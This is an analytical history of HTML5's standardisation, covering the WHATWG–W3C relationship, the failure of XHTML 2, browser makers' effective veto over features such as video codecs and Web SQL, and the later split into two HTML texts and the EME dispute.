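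The post conceded less than it seemed to. Berners-Lee still wanted a gradual transition to well-formed pages, which obey XML's syntax rules. Isolani's *Tim Berners Lee and reinventing HTML* (2006) quotes him admitting that people had doubted whether the old HTML group was accountable to those who commented on its work, but adding that the "breakaway WHAT WG" had no process or accountability measures of its own. A reader commenting on van Kesteren's *Victory* (2006) pointed out that Berners-Lee had not endorsed WHATWG's draft and might mean to develop a competing one.

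W3C staff wanted Wilson to chair the new group. Daniel Glazman, who developed an HTML editor and had belonged to the W3C's earlier HTML group, objected to a chair from a major browser maker. Wilson replied that he did not much want the job and had told the W3C he would consider it only if the other browser makers approved. He hoped to bring WHATWG's goals into the W3C, after which WHATWG could dissolve. He did not want the W3C to rubber-stamp WHATWG's draft, which still came with no patent promises.

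Patents also complicated who could join. Hickson wanted outsiders to have the same technical standing as W3C members. In the W3C's *Reinventing HTML*, a staff member supported that goal but could not see how to reconcile it with the patent policy. Under the same post, a WHATWG participant named Henri suggested asking people for a patent promise but not for membership fees or travel to meetings. When the group started in March 2007, the W3C let the public join, and participants agreed to the patent policy. The group soon had 147 participants, and van Kesteren, in *Progress on HTML*, guessed that it was already the W3C's largest group ever. Wilson was to co-chair it with Dan Connolly of the W3C.

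The W3C's patent policy gave browser makers a reason to return to it. Apple regarded `<canvas>` as its intellectual property and had made no promise about licensing it to users of a WHATWG specification. But a commenter on van Kesteren's post explained that Apple would have to license it free of charge if it became part of a W3C standard. Mozilla and Opera therefore had an interest in getting `<canvas>` into a W3C standard.

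### Adopting the WHATWG text

On 9 April 2007, Stachowiak (2007) sent the new group a proposal signed by two people each from Apple, Mozilla and Opera. The signatories asked the group to adopt WHATWG's two specifications as its starting point, call the result "HTML 5" and make Hickson the editor. In return, the three organisations would arrange for the W3C to share the copyright. The whole text would remain open to review and change.

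Another participant, Doug Schepers, asked what would happen if the group refused. Stachowiak answered that this was "a proposal, not an ultimatum". But the browser makers could go on without the W3C, as they had for three years. Van Kesteren had already argued that WHATWG should keep working at least until it was clear what the W3C group would do.

Some participants objected to starting from the draft and wanted to start from HTML 4, or from nothing. Others wanted browsers to reject any faulty HTML5 page, hoping that authors would then learn to write correct ones. Lachy answered that browsers would still have to read all the old pages. Others were surprised to find obsolete features such as scrolling text in the draft. WHATWG's participants explained that browser makers were to support these features for the sake of old pages, but authors were not to use them. By mid-May the list had received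 more than 3,500 messages in two and a half months.

The co-chairs put the proposal to a formal survey, which 102 participants answered. On 9 May Connolly (2007) announced a "critical mass of support" for all three parts, "though not quite consensus". The remaining objections concerned the draft's relationship to XForms, HTML 4 and SGML, the markup system on which HTML 4 was formally based. The co-chairs decided that the group could deal with these over time. They named the specification HTML 5, began a review of the WHATWG text, and welcomed Hickson and Hyatt as its editors.

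Three years earlier, participants in the W3C's workshop had voted down Hickson's proposal to extend HTML. Different people were deciding this time, so the result doesn't show that the W3C's members had changed their minds. The 2004 workshop had been full of companies that made phones or sold XML products. The new group existed to work on HTML and was open to anyone interested, and WHATWG's participants had encouraged their readers to join. The new group also had a long, detailed draft to adopt, whereas in 2004 there had been a position paper and some early work on forms.

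The group had hoped to publish a first draft by June 2007 but published it in January 2008. Hickson continued to edit the text for both organisations until they began to publish separate versions.

### Why XHTML 2 failed

The W3C kept developing XHTML 2 after it returned to HTML. In March 2007 it gave the language its own working group and promised to watch whether there was a market for it. On 2 July 2009 W3C management announced that it would not renew the group's charter when it expired at the end of the year. W3C's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* (2009) explained that people needed a clear signal about the future of HTML. HTML 5 would have its own XML form for authors who wanted one. According to W3C's *XHTML 2 Working Group Charter Will Be Allowed to Expire* (2009), the organization moved more staff time to the HTML group, and W3C employee Mike Smith replaced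 Steven Pemberton, a leading supporter of XHTML 2, as head of its HTML work.

In *XHTML2*, Pemberton (2009) denied that the language was dead. He wrote that the W3C's Advisory Committee had voted to continue supporting the group, and that most of the work was finished. Governments used XForms, and Google and Yahoo supported RDFa, a way of labelling data within a page, but people could use these parts separately. The complete language was still unfinished, and Sivonen could not find it in any of the five leading browsers.

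Faster work by the W3C would probably not have persuaded browser makers to adopt XHTML 2. The W3C's slowness is one explanation for XHTML 2's failure, and the delay did give WHATWG time to write an alternative. Bray (2006), in *HTML Changeover*, judged the W3C's recent impact on HTML to be "essentially zero", though he admitted that he had got on very badly with its HTML group. But HTML5 was also slow. It did not become a W3C Recommendation until 2014, and browser makers built the parts they wanted before it was finished. The major browsers did not build in XForms, even though the W3C had completed it in 2003.

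Internet Explorer's lack of support for XHTML was a more serious obstacle, because a site that switched to XHTML 2 would have lost most of its visitors. Firefox, Opera and Safari could all read XHTML, but their makers did not implement XHTML 2 either. An XHTML 2 page needed a browser that supported the language. Internet Explorer also lacked most of HTML5's new features, but HTML5 pages could fall back on older ones there.

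Hickson (2009) blamed the XHTML 2 group itself, saying it had ignored the people who would have to implement its work, "and so the browser vendors ignored it". This is true but doesn't explain why all of them made the same choice, including Microsoft, which had little else in common with WHATWG. The best explanation is that XHTML 2 broke with old pages and offered browser makers few features that their users had asked for in return for supporting a second language. Sivonen (2009), in *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG*, gave the same two reasons. He disclosed that he was paid to work on HTML5, but the history of XHTML 1.0 supports him, since many developers adopted that language and browsers could treat it as HTML.

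Pemberton thought XHTML 2 could succeed without browser makers. PHP, a language for programming web servers, had succeeded without any browser supporting it. An author could likewise write a page in XHTML 2 and have a server or a script convert it for the visitor's browser. This was a reasonable plan for an organisation that wanted a better format for its own documents, but the converted page could do only what browsers already allowed. Web developers who wanted built-in video still needed browser makers to add it.

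## Why a standard fails when browsers do not implement it

In July 2009, days after the W3C announced that it would close its XHTML 2 group, its HTML group argued about how much power one browser maker should have over HTML5. Hickson, who now worked for Google, had removed the text on video formats from the draft because Apple refused to implement the format that many people wanted. Robin Berjon asked on the group's mailing list since when a single vendor had a veto. Hickson answered that implementers would always have one unless the W3C gained some way to enforce its specifications. He wrote that people who write specifications have "zero power" to make anyone follow them, and that this was why he worked so closely with browser makers to find out what they wanted.

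### Hickson's premises

Hickson's argument depends on four premises, though he did not set them out as a list:

1. Nobody can force a browser maker to implement a specification.
2. A browser reaches its users whether or not it conforms.
3. Page authors cannot rely on a feature if a browser with many users lacks it.
4. A specification should describe what browsers do, so it should not require something that a major browser maker refuses to build.

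The W3C accepted the first premise, since it had never claimed the power to make members support its Recommendations. But Julian Reschke objected that implementers sometimes build things they don't want to. Hickson (2009) replied that his claim held "in any market where deployment happens regardless of conformance". This restriction is the second premise, and it excludes many markets, such as mobile phones in 2004, when phone makers had to satisfy network operators. Browser makers had no such customer to satisfy before they could reach their users.

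Tab Atkins (2010) defended the third premise on the WHATWG list. He wrote that authors can't use a feature if a browser with significant market share lacks it, and that complaints about fairness will not change that. Browser makers therefore get their veto from having users, and he recalled Hickson putting the necessary share at around 1 per cent. The claim that authors can't use such a feature is too strong, because they can use some features with a fallback for other browsers, and a very useful feature may be worth adopting even if a site loses a few visitors.

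The fourth premise is a choice about what a standard is for. Sam Ruby, a co-chair of the HTML group, thought HTML5 could go ahead without Apple's support. He understood WHATWG's goal to be two complete implementations by 2022, which Mozilla, Google and Opera could supply, and he doubted that anyone knew what Apple would support by then. Hickson replied sarcastically that the group could give up on Safari, then Mozilla when it refused something else, then Chrome and Internet Explorer, until the text-only browser Lynx was the only one left. He added that browser makers who felt ignored would lose respect for the specification and depart from it further.

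A group could disregard one company's refusal of one feature without going all the way to Lynx. But Hickson had good reason to worry about the parts of HTML5 that every page depends on. The parsing rules were useful because all browsers could follow them, and would have lost much of that value if Microsoft had stayed out. His argument is weaker for a new, optional feature.

### Theora and H.264

The dispute began with the `<video>` element, which embeds video in a web page. To play it, a browser needs a codec, a method of compressing and decompressing video. An earlier draft of HTML5 had said that browsers should support a free codec called Ogg Theora. Hickson later replaced that recommendation with a note that no known codec satisfied everyone, and on 29 June 2009 he removed the note too.

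He explained the decision in a message to about 100 people who had commented on the subject. *Codecs for &lt;audio&gt; and &lt;video&gt;* (Hickson, 2009) lists the companies' positions as follows.

| Company | Theora | H.264 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Refused, citing a lack of hardware support and uncertainty about patents | Already used it |
| Google | Supported it in Chrome, but thought its quality too low for YouTube | Supported it in Chrome, but could not extend its licence to others who distributed Chromium |
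| Mozilla | Supported it | Refused, because no available licence would cover people who redistributed its software |
| Opera | Supported it | Refused, citing the cost of patent licences |
| Microsoft | Had not said whether it would support `<video>` at all | Same |

Google could pay for H.264 in Chrome, but anyone who built another browser from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, needed a separate licence. Mozilla had the same problem with everyone who redistributed Firefox. Apple could easily afford the H.264 fees, which were capped, but worried about unknown patents on Theora. The owner of such a patent might keep quiet until a rich company had shipped the codec to millions of people, and then sue.

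Hickson considered requiring Theora anyway, since three browser makers were willing to support it. He decided this would achieve nothing, because those three would support it regardless and the others would ignore the requirement. YouTube would keep sending H.264 video rather than stop serving iPhones, and Apple's customers would get better pictures, or use less bandwidth, than people whose browsers followed the specification.

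He said he would treat any other browser maker the same way. Even if Mozilla refused to support H.264 because it believed 264 was an evil number in numerology, he said, he still could not make the standard require H.264. Knowing a company's reasons could help in persuading it or finding an alternative, but those reasons did not affect what he could require in the standard.

He did not apply this to every missing feature. HTML5 contained many features that at least one browser had not yet built. Kasting (2009), who worked on Chrome, distinguished these from the codecs, which companies had refused to support.

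Silvia Pfeiffer thought Hickson underestimated what a standard could do. She argued that if HTML5 named a codec, web developers and hosting companies would have the confidence to choose it, even while some browser makers refused to implement it. She called waiting for the market to settle on one "a defeat of the standardisation process". In a second message under the same title, Hickson (2009) replied that people trusted the specification because it was accurate. If it said that everyone agreed on Theora when they did not, readers would begin to doubt the rest. He added that very little of HTML5 had been written ahead of the browsers.

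Hickson expected one codec to win eventually, once it was free to implement and distribute, had decoder chips on the market, was popular enough to justify the patent risk, and compressed well enough for large sites. In 2009 neither candidate met all these conditions. Web authors could list two files in one `<video>` element so that each browser would play the one it supported, but they had to encode and store every video twice.

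### Mozilla and Web Databases

Mozilla refused to implement Web Databases, later renamed Web SQL Database, which stored data in the browser so that a web application could work offline. It let scripts send the browser commands in SQL, the language most developers already used for their server databases. Safari, Chrome and Opera supported it.

Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010) objected that the proposal depended on one piece of software. The browsers that supported it used SQLite, a free database library. No standard described the version of SQL that SQLite accepts, and the best description was SQLite's own manual. Mozilla feared that websites would depend on the library's details, so that any change to it could break them. Mozilla preferred IndexedDB, an interface that lets scripts store and look up records without SQL.

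Mozilla had also invited web developers to its offices, where they sketched a simpler interface on a whiteboard. Many were nevertheless resigned to SQL because it already worked in some browsers. Developers who commented under Mozilla's post were mostly hostile. One had written an application for Safari and Chrome and wanted the same code to work everywhere. Another had built something like IndexedDB on a server and found that simple operations became hard and complex ones nearly impossible.

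Apple's Stachowiak thought Mozilla's reasoning was circular. Hickson had offered to specify the SQL dialect fully, but saw little point while Mozilla would refuse it anyway, and Mozilla then gave the missing specification as a reason to refuse. Stachowiak called this "somewhat disingenuous". Sicking (2009), a Mozilla developer, replied that he saw no good way to specify the dialect. If the specification stayed close to SQLite, every browser would have to include SQLite 3.6.19 long after SQLite's developers had stopped fixing that version's bugs. If it departed from SQLite, each browser maker would probably have to write a database engine.

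Later events supported Sicking. The specification ended up requiring the dialect of SQLite 3.6.19, and Google's *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* cites this as a reason for removing the feature. Google had to keep updating SQLite for security, but the standard required the behaviour of an old version. WebKit dropped Web SQL in 2019, and Chromium did so in version 119. The developers who complained to Mozilla also had a valid point, since Google conceded that the alternatives lack a strong query language and that "People want SQL on the web for a reason".

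Participants disagreed about whether Mozilla had vetoed the SQL feature. In July 2009 Hickson had listed it beside Theora as an example of a veto, saying he was taking SQL out of the draft on web storage because Mozilla would not implement it. A year later, Mozilla's Mike Shaver (2010) disputed a similar statement, saying that Hickson had removed the feature before Mozilla was certain it would refuse. Mozilla did think SQL was a bad direction for the web and did not belong in HTML5 itself, but Shaver did not consider that quite a veto.

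Microsoft was uninterested too. In November 2009 Opera's Charles McCathieNevile (2009) wrote that two major players were uninterested, in reply to Stachowiak, who had named them as Mozilla and Microsoft. Both had said that a full specification of the dialect would not change their minds. Some people at Mozilla were less eager to end the work. Robert O'Callahan wrote in *Let's turn WebDatabase into a WG Note* (2009) that it was premature to abandon the proposal, and Sicking said he would not stand in the way if others wanted to make it a Recommendation.

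The W3C's rules required several independent implementations before the specification could advance. McCathieNevile expected Opera's and Apple's to qualify, but Sicking (2009) did not consider two programs independent if both were built on SQLite. A year later the W3C stopped work on the specification because, according to *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010), every interested implementer had used SQLite.

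The joint refusal by Mozilla and Microsoft can therefore fairly be called a veto of the specification. Hickson would not specify the SQL dialect without them, and until it was specified, nobody was likely to build the feature on anything but SQLite. But "veto" is misleading for the feature itself, which stayed in Chrome for more than a decade after the W3C gave up on it.

### What browser makers built unwillingly

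The best evidence against "zero power" came from Mozilla. Sicking (2009) told Hickson that Firefox's developers had several times added features they did not want, because leaving them out would have been worse. They thought SVG was too complicated, but added it because they wanted some format for scalable drawings. In the Netscape days, pressure from governments and the public led the browser's developers to support P3P, a format for describing websites' privacy practices. They removed it once P3P had failed and the pressure had gone. They also added a DOM feature called NodeIterator, which Sicking considered useless, partly to comply with the Acid3 test.

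Acid3, a public test page that scored each browser out of 100, was one of the most effective ways of pressing browser makers to conform. Hickson had written it himself, although he said that specification authors had no power. Kasting thought the test did not count against Hickson's argument, because it covered specifications that nobody had disputed for years. O'Callahan (2009) disagreed. He wrote that many browser developers had doubted the value of SVG animation and built it mainly because of pressure from specifications and tests, though he conceded that nobody had flatly refused to build it. Acid3 seems to have worked on browser makers who were reluctant but had no strong reason to refuse, whereas Apple thought it had a strong reason to refuse Theora.

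Browser makers can also proceed without one that stays out. Microsoft took no part in the early work on HTML5, so WHATWG ignored the company, even though its browser had by far the most users. Aryeh Gregor (2010) used this to argue that the veto was a practical rule with exceptions. In Gregor's account, the veto worked because browser makers mostly agreed on what they wanted, and WHATWG could coordinate the rest if one refused in bad faith. Once Microsoft showed interest in implementing HTML5, its comments led to changes, as other participants' comments did.

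Hickson allowed for exceptions of this kind. If a browser maker with notable market share flatly refused to implement a feature, he would remove it and look for an alternative the company would accept. But if Microsoft demanded that the web replace HTML with Silverlight, its own system for web applications, he would not comply, because the switch would abandon backward compatibility.

Even several browser makers together did not always get what they wanted. Shaver recalled that Mozilla and Google had designed similar ways for web applications to work offline, but that Hickson had specified an entirely different one over both companies' objections. Mozilla then changed its software to match, late in development, and Shaver wondered whether it should have refused. He thought the system gave more influence to companies that refused in silence than to those that explained their reasoning. He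 also thought a company whose business was threatened by the web could build a browser and then decline to implement features that competed with that business. O'Callahan wanted companies at least to justify their vetoes in public instead of "passing secret notes to Hixie" (Hickson).

Voting against a standard gave a company much less power than refusing to implement it. Shaver described how IBM voted against a new edition of the JavaScript standard because it left out a feature IBM wanted, but the edition passed anyway.

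### The argument as a coordination game

A small game with invented numbers shows when a browser maker's refusal to add a format amounts to a veto. Three browsers, A, B and C, have 60, 25 and 15 per cent of users. Their makers decide whether to add a new format, and page authors then decide whether to use it.

A page in the old format reaches everyone and is worth 1 per visitor. In the new format it is worth 1 + *g* to a visitor whose browser supports the format and nothing to anyone else. If a share *s* of visitors have such a browser, the author gains by switching when

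*s*(1 + *g*) > 1, or *s* > 1/(1 + *g*).

If the new format makes a page 25 per cent better, *g* is 0.25 and the author needs 80 per cent of visitors to have it. A and B together have 85 per cent, so C cannot block the format. But A and C together have only 75 per cent, so B can block it, and so can A. In general, a browser can block a format if its share is larger than *g*/(1 + *g*), which here is 20 per cent.

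The more useful a format is, the more users a browser must have to block it. If the format doubled a page's value, only a browser with more than half of all users could block it. Hickson's figure of around 1 per cent is right for a feature that improves a page by about 1 per cent and has no fallback.

With a fallback, visitors with other browsers get the old version, and providing both versions costs the author *k* per visitor. The new format is then worth using if *s* × *g* > *k*. If *k* is 0.05, a share of 20 per cent is enough. A or B could then introduce the format alone, and no browser could block it.

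WHATWG's founders together had less than 4 per cent of users in 2004, so even with a fallback, authors would have used a format that only the founders' browsers supported only if it cost them less than 0.01 per visitor. That explains why Hickson favoured features like `<input type="time">`, whose fallback required no extra work from the author.

A browser maker loses 3 by adding the format and gains 10 if authors use it. If the format stops old pages from working, the maker loses another 20.

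| Browser maker's choice | Authors use the new format | Authors keep the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Add a format that leaves old pages working | 7 | −3 |
| Add a format that breaks old pages | −13 | −23 |
| Add nothing | 0 | 0 |

An outcome is stable if no browser maker could do better by changing only its own decision. If a format breaks old pages, the only stable outcome is that no browser maker adds it. XHTML 2 came close to this case. A browser could have kept a second engine for old pages, but its maker would have had to pay for both engines.

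A compatible format without a fallback has two stable outcomes. In the first, all three makers add it, authors use it, and each maker gets 7. In the second, no maker adds it. A maker that added it alone would lose 3, because even A has too few users to persuade authors to use it. With a fallback, the second outcome is no longer stable, because A or B would gain by adding the format first.

A formal body's endorsement can determine which of the two stable outcomes occurs, as Pfeiffer hoped. B's maker will add the format if it thinks the chance that authors will use it is above 30 per cent, the point at which the expected benefit (10 × 0.3) equals the cost of 3. If an endorsement raises its estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, B's maker will add the format. The same reasoning supports Hickson's reply to Pfeiffer. If only one endorsed format in five has caught on, B's maker has no reason to raise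 its estimate above 20 per cent when the next one is endorsed.

Endorsement can also lower the cost of implementing a feature. The W3C's free patent licences, for example, might cut a browser maker's expected cost from 12 to 3. But they could not have settled the codec dispute, because they did not cover patents held by outsiders. Apple feared claims from unknown owners of patents on Theora, and some owners of H.264 patents would not license them free of charge. Apple stood to lose more than it gained by supporting Theora, as did Mozilla with H.264, so a requirement in HTML5 would not have changed either company's decision. Endorsement could also do little when browser makers later opposed the W3C's DOM 4.1.

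The game leaves out the companies' other businesses. Shaver's hypothetical firm would lose money if the new format succeeded, so it would refuse to implement the format even if doing so cost nothing.

### Exit, voice and the choice of a standards body

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. People usually listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave, but Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain.

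Browser makers could argue in a working group, and if they lost, they could decline to build the feature or set up another group, as they did in 2004. The complaint Microsoft's Wilson recalled making to W3C staff in 2006 carried weight because browser makers could ignore XHTML 2. Shaver's objection to silent refusals is close to Hirschman's warning. A page author could stop using a feature, but could not solve the problem by switching to a browser that supported Theora, H.264 and Web SQL if most visitors used other browsers.

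Economists have also studied how companies choose among standards bodies. In the model of Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, a sponsor wants users to adopt its technology and picks a body to certify it. A tough body is less likely to approve, but users take its approval more seriously. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write the users' benefit as

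*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*.

Here *a* is the technology's known strength, *b* is a quality that only the standards body can discover, and *c* is what the sponsor concedes to users, such as free patent licences. The body endorses the technology if *U* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the body gives to it. A body with a high *α* will approve some technologies that are bad for users. Users know this, so its approval persuades them only if *a* is already high. A sponsor with a strong technology can therefore choose a body with a high *α* and concede little, while one with a weak technology needs a body with a lower *α* and must concede more.

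Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies and found, as they expected, that the bodies friendliest to sponsors demanded the fewest concessions. WHATWG fit this pattern in 2004, since its founders ran it themselves and it asked for no patent promises. They could do this because they were extending a language that every website already used. When they wanted Apple's patent commitment on `<canvas>`, they had a reason to go back to a stricter body.

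The basic model also fits browsers less closely because it assumes that a sponsor needs approval to persuade someone else to adopt its technology. Browser makers were the first to adopt their own proposals, and could release a feature to millions of people before any standards body had examined it.

Chiao and colleagues also describe an older model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which two firms choose between incompatible technologies. In their model, a committee is more likely than the market to reach a good agreement but usually takes longer, and a mixture of the two tends to do best. Browser makers combined the two for HTML5, negotiating over the text while they shipped parts of it.

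### Page authors and disabled users

On 8 July 2009 Shelley Powers, a web developer and writer, protested in *formal objection to one vendor/one vote* (Powers, 2009) that the veto gave "ultimate power to five companies": Google, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera. She thought it left everyone else without a say, and that web designers, developers and accessibility experts might as well go home. She expected a race to the bottom, in which each company would cripple the open web to favour its own products. She also pointed out an inconsistency, since Microsoft had not said whether it would support `<canvas>`, SVG, MathML or the XML form of HTML5. If its silence counted as a refusal, Hickson would have to remove them all.

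She proposed that a feature should go into HTML5 once three browser makers had committed to it, which would put pressure on the rest. Dan Connolly of the W3C, whose reply appears in Powers (2009), was willing to consider this but saw a problem with counting companies, since three of them might have fewer users than the fourth. The rule would also have returned Theora to the standard without making Safari support it.

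Connolly suggested that "one vendor, one veto" was not so different from the W3C's own idea of consensus, under which the group tried to satisfy every objector. But the W3C sought consensus among web developers and others as well as browser makers, and he admitted that the HTML group had not worked out how to balance them. He also told Powers that she could formally object only to a group decision, and the group had not made one about codecs; Hickson had changed the draft by himself. Powers accepted that her timing was wrong, but still worried about groups with few representatives, especially those concerned with accessibility.

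Hickson's partial answer for disabled users was that the makers of assistive technology, such as the screen readers that read pages aloud to blind people, were implementers too and had their own veto. HTML 4 included two attributes, `axis` and `scope`, meant to help such software explain tables. He cited them as proof that accessibility features work only if the software's makers support them. He was right, but this gives the veto to the companies that sell screen readers, and the people who use them still have none, like other users.

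John Foliot (2009) of Stanford thought users and authors could put more pressure on browser makers if they had the W3C speaking for them. A company that held out against every other browser maker, the W3C and web authors would risk bad publicity and the loss of users. Hickson thought that requiring Theora in HTML5 would weaken developers' requests to Apple, because Apple might dismiss them as routine checks on its conformance. A developer who asked for Theora when no standard required it would show that he really needed it. Neither offered much evidence, but Sicking's account of P3P suggests that public pressure can work while it lasts.

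One of the HTML group's design principles, the "priority of constituencies", ranked users' needs above those of page authors, and authors' needs above those of browser makers. Hickson agreed with this order, but in a remark quoted by Gruber (2008), he said that if browser makers ignored a specification, the people who wrote it were "just fiction writers".

The two positions are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. A browser maker can veto an option, but that does not settle which to choose among the options all browser makers would accept. Hickson could have followed authors' preferences in those cases, and the offline feature shows that he could overrule browser makers when he wanted to. The critics' stronger complaint was about who made that choice.

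During a dispute over how pages should supply images of different sizes to phones and larger screens, Jeffrey Zeldman, a web designer and publisher, complained that the priority of constituencies conflicted with how WHATWG worked (*The Unbearable Lightness of HTML5*, 2012). Google paid Hickson's salary, his decisions were final, and he did not have to explain them or prefer a developer's advice to a browser maker's. Zeldman understood that browser makers liked this arrangement because they had engineers on the payroll waiting to build things, and under Hickson work got done. He suggested that unhappy developers take their ideas to the W3C, which was working on HTML5 in parallel, though he doubted that much would change.

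## Two versions of HTML and the browser makers' own rules, 2011 to 2017

When Zeldman suggested in 2012 that unhappy developers take their ideas to the W3C, the W3C and WHATWG already had different plans for HTML. In January 2011, Hickson's *HTML is the new HTML5* announced that WHATWG would drop the number and call its specification "HTML". The specification became a Living Standard, which WHATWG updates continuously without dividing it into versions. Hickson had meant to finish HTML5 in 2011 and publish a snapshot, or fixed copy, in 2012. But people kept asking for new features, and he did not want to finish HTML5 before adding them. The W3C would keep preparing the snapshot.

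The announcement mostly described what WHATWG was already doing. By 2010 WHATWG's text included features that the W3C's left out. Doug Schepers asked the two organisations to publish an identical HTML5 and put newer material in a separate document. Hickson (2010) replied that WHATWG had tried this for about a year and that nobody read the matching version. He thought there could be ten specifications of HTML or none, as long as browsers behaved alike.

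### The arguments for and against fixed versions

WHATWG wanted one text that matched what browsers did. Browser makers often found mistakes in a specification when they built part of it. Hickson could correct a mistake in a Living Standard as soon as he got to it, though in 2012 he admitted he was about six months behind. A snapshot would keep the mistake until the W3C published a new snapshot. An Opera employee commented under Hickson's announcement that browser makers "have no use for snapshots" and would always read the latest text.

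Many web developers who commented there were angry. One complained that WHATWG was treating the nightly build, the unfinished version of a program that developers produce each day, as the standard. Another pointed out that people cite specifications in contracts, so the text has to stay the same. The announcement also increased suspicion about who was in charge. Computerworld's *html standard without boundaries* compared contributors to WHATWG's mailing list with concerned citizens at a city council meeting, because only a small group had full membership.

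The developers had less reason to fear sudden changes than they thought, because browser makers can rarely change a feature once websites depend on it. In HTML5 Doctor's *Interview with Ian Hickson, HTML editor*, Hickson gave the example of `pushState()`, a command that lets a script change the address that the browser shows. The command requires an argument that browsers ignore, but by the time Hickson learned this, major sites were using the command, so he had to leave the argument in. But this constraint protected only features already in use. Lawson and Foliot pointed out in *HTML as a Living Standard* that WHATWG's text mixed widely supported features such as `<canvas>` with "wildly experimental" ones such as `<device>`, an early attempt to let pages use a camera.

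The W3C's case for a snapshot was strongest outside the browser industry. Television standards bodies in the United States and Japan built on the W3C's HTML5, according to statements that W3C (2017) published with a later standard. A television may go years after its sale without a software update, so its manufacturer needs to know which features to include. When the W3C declared the definition of HTML5 complete in December 2012, its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, said more generally that "businesses know what they can rely on" (W3C).

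Patents were another reason. A company's lawyers can check a fixed text against its patents and decide which to license, but they cannot do this for text that may change the next day. Carr (2012), who worked at Intel, replied to Hickson's defence of living standards that anyone who wanted more patent licensing had to accept snapshots, and that people who did not care about licensing could have a simpler process.

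### Separate editors and separate texts

In 2012 Hickson and the chairs of the W3C's HTML group agreed that someone else should edit the W3C's version. Hickson (2012), in *Update on the relationship between the WHATWG HTML living standard*, explained that the W3C now wanted to produce a snapshot under its "venerable" process, while WHATWG wanted to keep fixing errors and adding features. The W3C had also split its text into several specifications, which WHATWG had tried before returning to a single document.

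The two organisations had shared a database of reported errors. Hickson and W3C staff used scripts to copy every report so that each side could decide how to handle it. Hickson hoped WHATWG would regain its pre-2007 pace, and WHATWG's *Relationship update on HTML Living Standard and W3C HTML5* (2012) also predicted faster work.

Some browser makers helped the W3C with its version of HTML rather than siding with WHATWG against it. By 2014, Google, Microsoft and Adobe had paid for extra W3C staff, and the W3C's HTML5 editors included employees of Microsoft and Apple. Stachowiak, an Apple employee, was one of the HTML group's three chairs. Browser makers could use WHATWG's text to build their browsers and still want the W3C's patent licences.

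The W3C made HTML5 a Recommendation on 28 October 2014. Redmondmag's *HTML5 W3C Recommendation* (2014) reported that the group had exchanged 45,000 messages to settle 4,000 "errors, ambiguities, and controversies". According to W3C's *Open Web Platform Milestone Achieved with HTML5 Recommendation* (2014), over sixty companies had committed to license their patents free of charge, and the test suite had grown to more than 100,000 tests. The W3C thanked Hickson first, as the specification's principal architect.

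The W3C published HTML 5.1 in November 2016 and HTML 5.2 in December 2017. Its editors kept copying material from WHATWG's text, as WHATWG's licence allowed, and made changes of their own. The W3C also worked on its own versions of several related WHATWG specifications, including those for the DOM, URLs and Streams (a way for scripts to handle data as it arrives). Such a copy goes out of date whenever WHATWG corrects the original, and a developer who finds the copy through a search engine may not know the original exists.

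In 2012 Hickson thought the two texts might fork, but he told The Verge that they were unlikely to do so "in a way that is harmful", as Creative Bloq's *HTML5 gets the splits* reported. Steve Faulkner, who became one of the W3C's editors, objected to Hickson calling WHATWG's text canonical. Faulkner wrote that browser makers had no special authority to decide what counts as good practice for page authors. Hickson explained that he had only meant that WHATWG's first priority was describing what browsers implemented. Reschke (2012) answered that both texts described features nobody had implemented, and that WHATWG's seemed to contain more of them.

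Faulkner had a good point about the rules for authors. Browser makers largely settled how an engine should behave by building it, so if the W3C's text described behavior that no browser had, it was wrong in practice. But building an engine can't settle how an author should use a heading or describe a picture for a blind visitor. For example, both texts came to include `<main>`, which marks a page's main content. The W3C told authors to use it only once per page, while WHATWG set no such limit at the time. A page that used it twice worked in every browser and followed WHATWG's text, but it broke the W3C's rule.

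Faulkner's employer, the accessibility consultancy The Paciello Group, had warned about this at the time of the split. WHATWG still used the name HTML5 for some editions of its text, and the group's *w3c html and whatwg html split affect on html accessibility* (2012) predicted that web authors would increasingly be unsure which rules they were following. By 2017 WHATWG also acknowledged "confusion around which version of a standard to use". There is less evidence that website visitors suffered, since browser makers mostly followed WHATWG's text.

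### Encrypted Media Extensions

Browser makers could also get their way inside the W3C. In February 2012 employees of Microsoft, Google and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a way for browsers to play copy-protected video without a plug-in such as Flash or Silverlight. Film studios required streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software that tries to stop customers from copying what they watch. With EME, a film plays in four steps:

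1. The website sends an encrypted video file, which identifies the keys needed to decrypt it but does not contain them.
2. The browser hands the file to a content decryption module, a separate program that usually comes from a DRM company.
3. The module asks for the keys. A script on the page passes this request to the website's key server and brings back the answer.
4. The module decrypts the film so that the visitor can watch it.

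EME standardises the interface that the script uses, but not how the module works inside or the messages it exchanges with the key server. These messages differ between DRM systems, so a website needs a different key server for each.

Hickson answered on the W3C's list that the proposal was "unethical" and would not even provide robust protection. His employer, Google, had helped write the proposal. Berners-Lee nevertheless ruled in September 2013 that the subject was within the HTML group's scope, according to W3C (2016).

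Mozilla disliked EME because nobody outside the DRM company could inspect the decryption module for security holes. But in May 2014 it announced that it would support EME. Mozilla (2014) explained that it had "little choice", since Google and Microsoft had already shipped EME and Netflix alone accounted for a third of North American bandwidth in the evening. It expected many users to switch browsers if Firefox could not play films. To limit the security risk, it put Adobe's module in a sandbox, away from the user's files and the network.

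Mozilla had faced a similar problem with H.264. It refused to support the format, but websites kept sending H.264 video to Firefox users through plug-ins, and in 2012 Mozilla gave in. These two cases show a weakness in the earlier coordination game. The game gave a browser maker that adds nothing a payoff of 0 whatever authors do, but Mozilla lost users by refusing a format that the large video sites had already chosen.

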